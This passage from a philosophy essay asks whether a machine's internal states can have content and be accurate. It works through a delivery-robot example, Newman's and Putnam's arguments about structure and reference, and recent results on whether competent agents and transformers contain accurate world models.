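Training therefore raises the score of the right token and lowers all the others, most strongly those that the model had wrongly scored highly. A sentence about the Louvre might raise the score of "France" after "Paris" and lower that of "Texas", and a sentence about Texan towns would do the opposite. Over many sentences, the distinction between the two places spreads through the model's settings, although no single number stands for either.

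This helps with Sita's bat, since context can select one profile over another without anyone deliberately choosing a meaning. It also plausibly explains some false answers as cases where the model activates the wrong profile. But the imaginary community with different meanings would produce a model with the same profiles, so profiles can't replace history. It seems that history connects "Paris" to two places, and the internal organisation determines which of them a given sentence is about. Rhee's evidence for profiles in real models is indirect, and Rhee doesn't claim that the models understand anything.

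### Adding a camera

Suppose the delivery company connects a text-trained language model to its robot's camera. When the robot faces the cardboard cut-out, the model prints "There is a child ahead." These philosophers' views have fairly clear consequences for this case, though not all of the philosophers discuss one like it.

| View | What the camera adds | The printed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | More symbols to process | Has only the meaning that people give it |
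| Fodor in 1980 | Possibly the right causal link | Depends on which links count |
| Harnad | The missing connection, if the model learns to sort children from other things by sight | False, if it has learned this |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Nothing that "child" needs in order to refer | False, if the model belongs to the community of English speakers |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Nothing by itself, since the training matters | False, if training rewarded truthful statements |
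| Williams | Tasks that involve the street directly | Depends on whether training favoured true or merely likely descriptions |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | More numbered tokens, and no intentions | Neither true nor false |
| Rhee | Another source of distinctions for the profile of "child" | False in a derivative sense, if the model has activated that profile |

On the externalist view, the word "child" differs from R because English speakers have used it for centuries to distinguish children from other solid things, which the robot's training never did. A model that inherits the word could inherit that distinction too. The sentence would then be false in front of the cardboard cut-out, even if the robot's camera could never tell it from a child.

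On all these views, a camera could make the model's descriptions of the street more accurate, so an improvement wouldn't show which view is right. The company could train two copies of the model with the same camera, teaching one to match pictures with captions and penalizing the other for false reports about the pavement. Both might print the same sentence at the toy shop. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that the second copy misrepresents what is there and that the first probably doesn't, whereas for Hattiangadi and Schoubye both sentences are equally meaningless. An experiment like Williams's could show whether the copies rely on different internal structures, but not whether meaning also requires an intention.

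## What a stream of coded signals can and cannot reveal

Suppose that training, history or causal links do give the delivery robot's states content. One might still doubt that those states could ever be accurate, because everything the robot has to go on arrives as numbers. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine receives nothing from the world except codes, such as brightness values or tokens.
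2. The codes do not resemble the things that cause them.
3. Whatever the machine builds out of the codes doesn't resemble those things either.
4. A picture of the world is accurate only if it resembles the world.
5. Therefore the machine's picture of the world is not accurate.

People rarely write the argument out in full, but something like it seems to lie behind the remark that a computer "only sees numbers".

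If the argument works against robots, it also works against people. A brain receives nerve impulses, and an impulse in the optic nerve is neither red nor shaped like a child. Kuipers, in *Consciousness*, describes robots and people with the same equations:

(ẋ, ẇ) = F(x, w, u)

z = G(x, w)

Here x is the state of the body, w is the state of the surroundings, and the dots stand for how fast they change. The commands to the motors or muscles are u, and the sensor readings are z. The agent receives z and chooses u. It has no direct access to x or w, and it doesn't know F, which describes the physics of its body and surroundings, or G, which determines how its sensors respond to them. In a person, z has millions of components, from receptors in the eyes, ears and skin. Two colour cameras produce more than 440 megabits per second, and Kuipers still considers robot senses much poorer than human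 ones. But the argument from codes doesn't depend on how much data the senses supply.

The comparison doesn't show which premise is false. A sceptic could accept that human pictures of the world are inaccurate too, but would then have trouble defending the second premise. To know that nerve impulses don't resemble the street, the sceptic has to know something about the street, and people learn about streets through nerve impulses.

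### Accuracy without resemblance

The first premise is true. The robot receives only codes, but those codes depend on the street and on what the robot does there. Many scenes could produce a given grid of brightness values, but far fewer could also produce the sequence of changes that follows as the robot rolls forward, stops and turns.

The second premise is true of qualities. The number 212 isn't bright, even if it records a bright patch of pavement. But things can also be alike in structure, which Newman (1928) defined exactly in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. For example, a drawing could have a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The drawing and the group have the same structure, because each dot corresponds to one person, and two dots share a line exactly when the two people know each other. The dots and lines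 don't otherwise resemble the people and their relationships. In this sense, a camera image can resemble the light that reaches the lens, and the robot's map can resemble the pavement, although the image and the map consist of numbers.

The fourth premise is false even if we allow this kind of resemblance. The photograph of Judy looks just as much like her twin, so resemblance is not enough for representation. Putnam (1981) points out in *Reason, Truth and History* that it isn't necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents Churchill and looks nothing like him. A single number in the robot's memory can likewise correctly represent that a solid object is ahead without being solid or having much structure.

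So the codes don't prevent the robot from having an accurate picture. It is harder to say how much they could help it find one, because many different worlds might produce the same codes.

### Cai and the coloured tiles

Cai is an imaginary agent from a thought experiment about how machines could learn about the world. At each moment it receives a row of four colours, each cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y). The first four rows are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and Cai has to predict the fifth.

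Cai assumes that it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is black, white or grey. The tiles change according to fixed laws, and what a tile does next depends only on itself and the tiles that share an edge with it. Four tiles share an edge with Cai, so it takes the four colours as signs of what is to its south, west, north and east, in that order, and it can't see the corner tiles.

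No tile in this world is cyan, magenta or yellow, so Cai can't use a theory about tiles to predict colours until it adds a bridge hypothesis. This is an assumption that links Cai's data format to states of the world or of its hardware. Cai has to guess the laws and the bridge together, and different pairs of guesses can fit the same rows. Here are two such pairs, simplified.

Hypothesis A has the simplest possible bridge, in which black tiles always appear as cyan, white ones as yellow and grey ones as magenta. Its laws have to be fairly complicated, because the second and fourth rows are identical but different things happen after them. Hypothesis A explains this with a corner tile that Cai can't see. This tile turns black every fourth moment, and the north tile turns black one moment later.

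Hypothesis B has simpler laws. The north tile alternates between black and white, the east tile alternates between grey and white, and the other two tiles that Cai can see never change. The complication is in the bridge, because Cai's north sensor takes two moments to start up and shows yellow until it is ready.

| Moment | Colours received | North and east tiles on A | North and east tiles on B |
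|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, grey | black, grey |
| 2 | CYYY | white, white | white, white |
| 3 | CYCM | black, grey | black, grey |
| 4 | CYYY | white, white | white, white |
| 5 | not yet known | white, grey, so CYYM | black, grey, so CYCM |

Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has received, but they describe different pasts. If B is true and Cai believes A, Cai has a false belief about the north tile's state at the first moment, even though A fully accounts for that row.

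A and B also predict different fifth rows. If B is right, the start-up period is over, so Cai will receive a colour that matches the north tile. If A is right, the hidden corner still has an effect and the four rows will repeat. So it matters whether Cai attributes a complication to the world or to its sensors, even when either would explain the data so far, because the two will behave differently later.

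Suppose the fifth row is CYYM. Cai could drop B, or keep it by supposing that the north sensor also fails at the fifth moment. But if Cai can keep adding such clauses to the bridge, it can keep any laws it likes. In the thought experiment's extreme case, the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complicated experience. Requiring the simplest possible bridge doesn't help either, because Cai would then conclude that the world is made of cyan, magenta and yellow patches arranged just as it receives them.

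A sensible learner therefore counts the complexity of the laws and the bridge together. One standard way is to give each hypothesis H a starting weight that halves with every bit needed to write it down:

weight(H) = 2^−(length of laws + length of bridge)

Suppose A takes 30 bits for its laws and 8 for its bridge, while B takes 18 and 15. The totals are 38 and 33, so B starts with 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of A. The first four rows don't change this ratio, because both hypotheses fit them exactly. The fifth row can overturn it, because a hypothesis inconsistent with that row is eliminated, however simple it is.

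The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. B is shorter in a language that has a short word for "start-up delay". Cai therefore needs some preferences before it receives any data. The data can later correct a bad preference between A and B, but they can't supply the initial preferences.

### When the bridge is wrong

The smear on the delivery robot's lens leaves two hypotheses about what its camera is recording. Either a dark upright object is on the pavement and the lens is clean, or the pavement is empty and the lens is greasy. Rolling forward can distinguish them, but only if the robot can revise its bridge, meaning its assumptions about how the world produces its camera signals.

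Suppose the engineers have permanently built in the assumption that a dark patch in the image comes from something dark in the street. The robot then cannot represent grease on the lens. When the patch stays in the same place in the image as the robot moves, the robot can at best conclude that an object is moving along the pavement in front of it at exactly its own speed. Its picture of the street is worse than that of a robot that receives the same readings but can attribute the patch to its lens.

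Engineers could build in a better assumption, but they can't anticipate every change to the hardware. Somebody may replace the camera with one that has a different lens, or a knock may tilt it. A machine can also go wrong by assuming that the world affects it only through its sensors. It may predict very well what a falling anvil looks like from below, yet have no hypothesis in which the anvil destroys the sensors and the readings stop. To consider that possibility, it needs to treat the hardware that does its predicting as another object in the world.

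### Rivals that predict the same thing

Data could separate A from B because the two predict different colours. Swapping black and white everywhere in hypothesis A, in both the laws and the bridge, gives another hypothesis, in which white tiles appear as cyan and black ones as yellow. This hypothesis always predicts the same colours as A, so no colours Cai receives can separate the two. They are also equally long, so a preference for short hypotheses doesn't help either.

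This may not be a loss. If "black" and "white" are just labels for two states that a tile can be in, Cai has written down the same hypothesis twice. If the tiles really have shades, apart from how they affect one another and Cai, then the two hypotheses describe different worlds and Cai will never know which one it is in. Cai could also add a second grid to A that never affects the first. No row of colours could refute the extra grid, although a rule that favours short hypotheses would reject it. The same is true of the suggestion that the grid exists only inside a computer, provided the program never makes a detectable error.

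In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of the world that causes them. If someone hears two different notes, something must differ in whatever reached the ear. If notes can be put in order by pitch, their causes must form a matching series. We can't say what the causes are like in themselves. Newman compared our knowledge of them to what a blind man could be told about a picture.

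Newman showed that Cai would be claiming almost nothing if it claimed to know only how the tiles are arranged and how they change. This looks like a good position for a machine because Cai would not have to know what black is.

### Newman's objection

Suppose the robot's map contains three items. It links the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. A child, a litter bin and a lamp post are on the pavement. If a link means "within a metre of each other", the map can be wrong. For example, if all three objects are within a metre of each other, the map is missing a link.

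If we ignore what the link means and keep only the structure, the robot's claim becomes that *some* relation among the three objects has the pattern on the map. We can pair the first item with the child, the second with the bin and the third with the lamp post, and define a relation R that holds between the child and the bin and between the bin and the lamp post, but not between the child and the lamp post. R has the right pattern, so the claim is true wherever the objects are standing, and it would be equally true of any other three objects.

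The same trick works for maps of any size. If f is any one-to-one pairing of the items on the map with the objects in the world, the required relation is

R = {(f(x), f(y)) : the map links x to y}

Three objects form three pairs, and each pair can be linked or not, which gives 2³ = 8 possible sets of links. All eight exist among any three objects, so the robot's claim could be false only if it gave the wrong number of objects. Newman concluded that if we knew only structure, the number of things in the world would be all that was left to discover.

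Newman also answered the objection that R is only a list of pairs and not a proper relation. He gave his answer for four objects, but it works for three. If we call the bin "b", the child "α" and the lamp post "β", R holds between exactly those objects whose names come from different alphabets. Having names from different alphabets is a real relation, although a trivial one.

To exclude it, one would have to separate important relations from trivial ones, but someone who knows only which things a relation connects has no basis for doing so. The only other option would be to treat importance as a basic feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap did something very similar in the same year. According to Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Carnap needed to rule out arbitrary lists of pairs, so he limited his theory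 to "founded" relations, roughly natural ones that people can experience, and suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman agree with Newman.

In the published text of his April 1928 letter to Newman, Russell admits that his statements about structure were either false or trivial. He explains that he had always assumed that perceptions are continuous in space and time with the events around them, which would give us direct knowledge of at least one relation. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter, so how much Russell meant to concede is open to dispute. Newman had suggested that Russell could save most of his theory by admitting direct knowledge of one such relation, but pointed out that it would then be hard to explain why we couldn't know other things about the world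 directly.

The objection does less damage to Cai than one might expect. Demopoulos and Friedman express Russell's view of a scientific theory as a sentence of this form:

There are T₁, …, Tₘ such that θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ)

The O's are terms for things we observe, such as Cai's colours, and keep their ordinary meanings. The T's stand for whatever lies behind those things, such as the states of tiles, and the sentence states only that something fills the places of the T's. θ is what the theory claims about them all. If the theory is consistent and all its predictions about what we observe are correct, Newman's trick guarantees that something will fill those places, as long as the world contains the right number of things.

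Cai can therefore still reject A or B when the fifth row arrives, because one of them predicts the wrong colours. But if it claims to know only structure, it can't hold that A is true and that some other consistent hypothesis with the same predictions is false. Russell wanted to say that we discover through physics how the world is arranged behind our perceptions, but Newman's objection leaves him able to claim knowledge of little more than the perceptions.

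### Putnam's cats and cherries

Newman kept the objects the same and found a relation among them that fit the structure. Hilary Putnam changed what the words refer to without changing which sentences are true.

Putnam's *Realism and Reason* (1977) starts with a theory that is ideal by every human standard. It is consistent and elegant, and it predicts every observation correctly. Because the theory is consistent, it is true of some collection of abstract objects, and if the world has infinitely many pieces, there is such a collection with exactly as many members. We can then pair each abstract object with a piece of the world and let the theory's words refer to those pieces, which makes the theory true of the world. Putnam asked what it could then mean to say that even an ideal theory might be false.

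Four years later he gave a version that applies to ordinary words. He begins with the sentence "A cat is on a mat" and invents two new terms, *cat\** and *mat\**. What they apply to depends on how things stand elsewhere:

| How things stand | A cat\* is | A mat\* is | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | a cherry | a tree | true | true |
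| Some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | a cat | a mat | true | true |
| No cat is on a mat | a cherry | a quark | false | false |

The last entry is false because a cherry can't be on a quark. The two sentences have the same truth value in every possible situation. The actual world contains cats on mats and cherries on trees, so cats\* are cherries. If we read "cat" as cat\* and "mat" as mat\*, "cat" refers to cherries, and the sentence is still true in exactly the same situations as before.

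In an appendix, Putnam proves that one can do this to a whole language at once. The proof uses a permutation P, a rule that reassigns each object in the world to an object so that no two go to the same one and none is left out. If a word used to apply to x, let it now apply to P(x), and treat words for relations in the same way:

x stands in relation R to y if and only if P(x) stands in relation R\* to P(y)

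Every sentence keeps its truth value, because the objects and the relations have moved together.

The same kind of permutation could be applied to the delivery robot's map. Suppose P sends the child to the bin, the bin to the lamp post and the lamp post to the child. The entry usually read as "the child is to the left of the bin" then means that the bin is left-of\* the lamp post, where left-of\* is a relation that holds between those two exactly when the child is to the left of the bin. If the map was right on the usual reading, it is also right on this one, and it supports the same predictions. More camera footage can't rule out the new reading, because the permutation also applies to anything the robot adds to its map.

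This seems to conflict with Kuipers's point that larger theories have fewer interpretations, so a rich stream of sensor data helps to "keep the hallucinations down". Both can be right. More data do eliminate rivals like Cai's hypothesis B, and would soon rule out reading the robot's map as a record of a chess game. Putnam's readings survive because they make the same predictions as the theory.

### "Just more theory"

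An engineer might object that we can build a machine to detect cats but not one to detect cats\*, because detecting a cat\* would require information about whether there was a cherry on a tree somewhere else. Putnam considers this objection and answers that we can reinterpret "detect" too, as detect\*, so that whenever a machine detects a cat, it detects\* a cat\*. He adds that "cat\*" seems more contrived than "cat" only because we started with "cat". Someone who started with the starred words would have to define "cat" by listing cases.

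Selection for true beliefs can't settle whether those beliefs are about cats or cats\* either. People who were wrong about most things wouldn't survive, and a robot that was wrong about most things would lose points in training. Putnam agrees that people need many true beliefs to survive, above all about what their actions will lead to. But the permuted reading makes the same beliefs true in the same circumstances.

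The most popular reply is that causes fix reference. Cats cause people to say "cat", and cherries rarely do. Putnam points out that this theory must also say which causes count. Textbooks are probably the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons, but "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks. His main answer is that the word "causes" needs a reference too. A permuted reading makes it refer to causes\* and keeps the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" true. The causal theory of reference is then just more theory, which one can reinterpret along with the rest.

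Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that Putnam had confused the causal theorist's claim with a different one. The causal theorist claims that words refer to the things that actually cause us to use them, whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and not that they refer to whatever makes the sentences of the causal theory true. Writing "the camera is plugged in" into the robot's memory doesn't plug the camera in. If the robot's states are about the street because the street affects them through the camera, then the street only has to affect them that way, and no sentence about cameras has to be true on every reading.

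Lewis also explains why Putnam's move is so hard to beat in a debate. Whatever constraint the defender proposes, the sceptic can ask what the words in the proposal refer to, and keep asking forever. The sceptic can't lose under these rules, but a proposal can be true even if nobody can defend it without using words.

Putnam would say that this makes it an inexplicable fact that one relation between words and things is reference and all the others aren't. He calls such a view a magical theory of reference. Lewis thinks the disagreement comes from the mistaken idea that speakers make a theory of reference true by deciding to use words in that way. If they did, Putnam could reinterpret that decision like anything else they said or thought. Lewis's position is easier to accept for the robot than for people, because nobody thinks the robot chose what its states would be about. Its engineers connected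 the camera and ran the training, and both had effects on R that don't depend on how anyone interprets a sentence.

Lewis didn't think causes were the whole answer, and preferred to look at the things words might refer to. Some classes, such as electrons, reflect real similarities in nature, and others are miscellaneous. He gives the example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to such a thing, but it is a poor candidate. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making our theory true against choosing natural referents. Physics supplies the most natural properties. Cats rank lower because getting from particles to cats takes a long chain of definitions, but cats\* would take a longer one.

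Putnam called this talk of privileged classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", which is a weak objection. A more practical worry is that naturalness rules out only the far-fetched readings. Lewis concedes that rabbits are hardly more natural than undetached parts of rabbits, another of the philosopher W. V. Quine's candidates for what "rabbit" might mean. Children, solid objects and upright shapes are all natural enough classes too. Naturalness can explain why R isn't about children\*, but we would still need something like the robot's training to choose among the three contents that people disagree about.

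According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he wanted to attribute the absurdity to metaphysical realism, the view that truth is a match between our words and a world of objects that exist independently of us. He proposed instead that truth is what it would be rational to accept under ideal conditions, and called this internal realism. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he eventually gave up that view too.

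### Unlimited data

Suppose the delivery company runs its robot for years, with perfect memory and unlimited computing power. The robot could learn which readings tend to follow which movements almost everywhere it goes. It would discover that some dark patches move with the lens, and that some child-shaped things are flat when it drives round them. If two hypotheses predict different readings anywhere the robot can go, it can in principle find out which one fails. This predictive structure is a large part of what engineers want from a world model, and theorems show that, under certain assumptions, such a model can be recovered from an agent's competent behaviour.

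A robot's data does not determine whether its picture of the world is accurate. Suppose one robot works on a real street and another on a film set, where the houses are painted fronts held up by scaffolding. As long as both stay on the pavement, their readings could be identical, and both might record that there is a house on the left, but only the first would be right. Driving round the back would expose the second robot's mistake, but only because the set is incomplete. If two worlds differed only in ways that no sensor could ever detect, wherever the robots moved, their readings would always be the same.

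More footage would not determine what R is about either. On a theory like Shea's, that depends on how training scored the robot's stops, which need not appear in the footage. An engineer with the training logs could know how the stops were scored while the robot had no evidence of it. If the company gave the robot the logs, they would arrive as more numbers, and the robot would need a bridge hypothesis to connect them with its own past.

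## Whether success shows that a machine's model is accurate

The delivery robot has only its data, but its engineers can watch what it does. If it keeps reaching the right doors without hitting anything, they may conclude that its model of the streets is roughly right. People reason the same way about a taxi driver who always finds the address. Two papers from the same 2025 machine-learning conference seem to conflict on whether this reasoning works for machines. One proves that a sufficiently competent agent must contain an accurate model of its environment. The other describes a network that predicts the paths of planets almost perfectly but shows no sign of having learned the law of gravity.

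### A theorem about competent agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe an environment by its possible states, the agent's possible actions, and a set of transition probabilities:

P_ss′(a) = the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s

A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities with a known maximum error. They make five assumptions:

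- There are finitely many states and at least two actions.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The probabilities stay the same over time.
- The agent always observes which state it is in.
- Given the same history and the same goal, the agent always does the same thing.

A goal is a sequence of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such sequences. "Collect the parcel, cross at the lights, reach the door" has a depth of three. Some goals are hard for anyone, so Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible one. Its failure rate is δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

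agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

They prove that if n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the delivery robot's brakes stop it on wet paving 70% of the time, and its failure rate is 0.1. The maximum error is then about 15 percentage points at a depth of 21, 7 points at a depth of 101 and 2 points at a depth of 1,001. Depth matters more than reliability, since even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at a depth of 1,001 is at most 6 or 7 points.

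The bound is much weaker for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, the error can be nearly five times the probability at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1. So a robot could be very competent in this sense and still be badly wrong about how often children run out in front of it.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works by giving a method for extracting the estimates, which needs no access to the agent's insides. To find out how likely the robot is to stop when it brakes on wet paving, a researcher gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

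- Brake now, then return to the wet paving N times and brake each time, stopping **at most** k times.
- Hoot now, then do the same, stopping **more than** k times.

The first action only shows which bet the agent has taken. If p is the probability of stopping and X is the number of stops in N attempts, the best possible chances of winning the two bets are Pr(X ≤ k) and Pr(X > k). The researcher raises k from 0 to N and notes the value k* at which the agent switches from the second bet to the first. The estimate is

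p̂ = k* / N

With ten attempts and p = 0.7, the chance of more than six stops is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 7, which gives the right answer. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error bound depends on the failure rate.

The method can also reveal a false model. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. A robot that consistently acted as if its brakes worked 90% of the time would switch at k = 9, and its engineers could say that its model was wrong by 20 percentage points.

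The theorem guarantees that information about the probability is somewhere in the agent, because the agent's choices depend on it. It does not establish whether any single internal state stands for the probability, in the way that R might stand for a solid object. Richens and colleagues also do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

Real agents rarely meet the assumption about failure rates. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

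### Agents with only short-term goals

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals with a depth of one, which concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better for agents with only such goals. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If braking is the best way to stop, the agent should brake whether braking works 99% of the time or 40%. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever value a given transition probability has, so no one can infer that value from its behaviour.

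The link between R and the brakes is similar to this case. Years without a collision would show that the robot brakes at the right moments, but not that it contains a model of how things move on a pavement.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the five assumptions. The agent may now choose its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the goal, and it may receive observations that don't fully reveal the state.

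For random policies, the researcher looks at which of the two first actions is more probable and notes where the balance tips. With N attempts, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

In the wet paving example, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 attempts (a depth of 101), the maximum error rises from 7 points to about 11. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the odds.

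More surprisingly, the result still holds when the agent can't see where it is, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually get back to the wet paving and brake there, even if it doesn't notice. It is therefore as likely to succeed as an agent that sees everything, and the only decision it has to get right is the first one, which depends on p.

In the limiting case, every state looks the same to the robot. If the researcher phrases the goals in terms of the true states, such as whether the robot really stops, the theorem still holds, because the robot must get the odds right to choose the better bet, even though it will never find out whether it won. If the goals concern only the robot's observations, the best policies are the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody can recover those probabilities from its behaviour.

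A robot with a covered lens couldn't have learned the odds from its camera, so someone who could see the street would have had to build them in or score the robot's choices. Success at goals about the world can therefore be evidence of accuracy that the robot's own data can't provide. Meeting goals about camera images is weaker evidence, because the robot on the film set could produce every image its engineers asked for and still be wrong about the houses.

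### Competence in some places and not others

No realistic agent is good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that follows a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires competence only up to a chosen depth, but it means that a single guarantee for the whole environment soon becomes worthless as goals get deeper.

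Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time and certify those where the agent's choices fit the true probability closely enough. In a 625-cell maze, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly ideal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the same agent often got stuck going in circles.

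To certify a transition, however, the researcher must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Someone who assumed that the agent was competent and inferred a model from its behaviour alone could end up with that false model.

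### From taxi routes to planets

The case against inferring accuracy from success comes mostly from networks that do one thing extremely well. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and four co-authors trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Almost all the turns in the networks' routes were legal. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the routes included streets that don't exist, some at physically impossible angles. The networks also performed badly when the researchers forced them to take detours.

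One could answer that the networks had learned to give directions, not to produce a map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested what a trained network does with a new task, using a method they call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way rather than another. For example, someone who knows Newtonian mechanics and sees the forces on a planet at a few points will work out the rest from masses and distances.

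In the simplest version, researchers give each state of a small world a random label, 0 or 1. They retrain the network on a few labelled examples, see how it labels the others, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = Pr( same label | same state )

D-IB = 1 − Pr( same label | different states )

Both scores are necessary, because a network that always answered 1 would do perfectly on the first. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One small world was a row of five positions, where a marker could move left, move right or stay put. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second. The moves it rated most likely were always legal, but this is easy to achieve because staying put is always legal. The transformer confused two middle positions, where the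 same moves are legal, more often than it confused a middle position with an end. Networks trained on the board game Othello made similar confusions.

### Orbits without gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

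In Newtonian mechanics, masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets from simple functions of these quantities and retrained the network on each. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different Newtonian states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

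F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the data were good enough.

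A smaller test of three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. Each model received a planet's path with the force at 10 of its 450 points and had to predict the force at the rest. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and these models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how Vafa's team encoded positions. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first. Before training, neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly corrected this, and a network that can't represent distances precisely will have trouble with a law that depends on them. When Liu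 and colleagues examined the published network, a circular orbit appeared in its encoding as four blurred clouds.

Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make them robust to their own errors. These networks predicted orbits better, but what they encoded depended on how many past positions they could use. When networks could use the last two positions, a probe could recover the gravitational force from their activity almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When they could use a hundred, the probe recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but could also recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit (0.998).

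There is a simple reason for this. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. A network that receives a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler could have done decades before Newton. The second method gave more accurate predictions because noise affected it less. In this experiment, choosing the network that predicted best would therefore have meant choosing the one that encoded forces less precisely.

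Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. Their Newtonian network also has limits. All of their planets orbited a sun with the same gravitational pull, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The probe result doesn't show that the network would use the force in a new task, which is what Vafa's team had tested.

The Keplerian network also had an accurate model of the planets' paths, which are ellipses in these simulations, but it had a poorer model of what keeps the planets in orbit.

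### Useful perception and accurate perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his co-authors make a similar case about animals in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They argue that natural selection favours perceptions that track what is good for the animal over those that track how the world is.

Suppose an animal looks for pools that are neither too shallow nor too deep, and it can have only two sensations, blue and red.

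| Depth of pool (metres) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the animal | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensation that tracks depth | red | red | red | blue | blue | blue |
| Sensation that tracks benefit | red | red | blue | blue | red | red |

If sensations track depth, red and blue pools have the same average benefit, 2, so the animal does no better than if it chose at random. If they track benefit, blue pools average 5 and red ones 0.5. Animals whose sensations track benefit will therefore do better, even though a one-metre pool and a six-metre pool look the same to them. Hoffman concludes that perception is like the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding what goes on inside it.

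Marlene Berke and three colleagues replied in *Cognitive Science* in 2022 that perception usually serves many goals. A person may want a stick for a campfire in the morning and for self-defence at night, but the stick doesn't look different when the goal changes. In their evolutionary simulations, the more independent goals a fixed perceptual system had to serve, the more accurately the fittest systems represented the world. For example, if the animal at the pools also needed the deepest water to hide from predators, it couldn't reliably choose a safe pool using a sensation that grouped six metres with one metre.

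This reply seems right about perception that serves many purposes, and it fits well with the theorem about general agents. It doesn't refute Hoffman's result for a single purpose, but even there, calling the perception inaccurate is questionable. On a theory like Millikan's, the second animal's blue sensation means that the pool is good for the animal, and the sensation is correct every time. It would be inaccurate only if its function were to indicate depth.

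### What each result takes for granted

These results differ in the tasks they consider, in the range of goals and in what they count as accurate.

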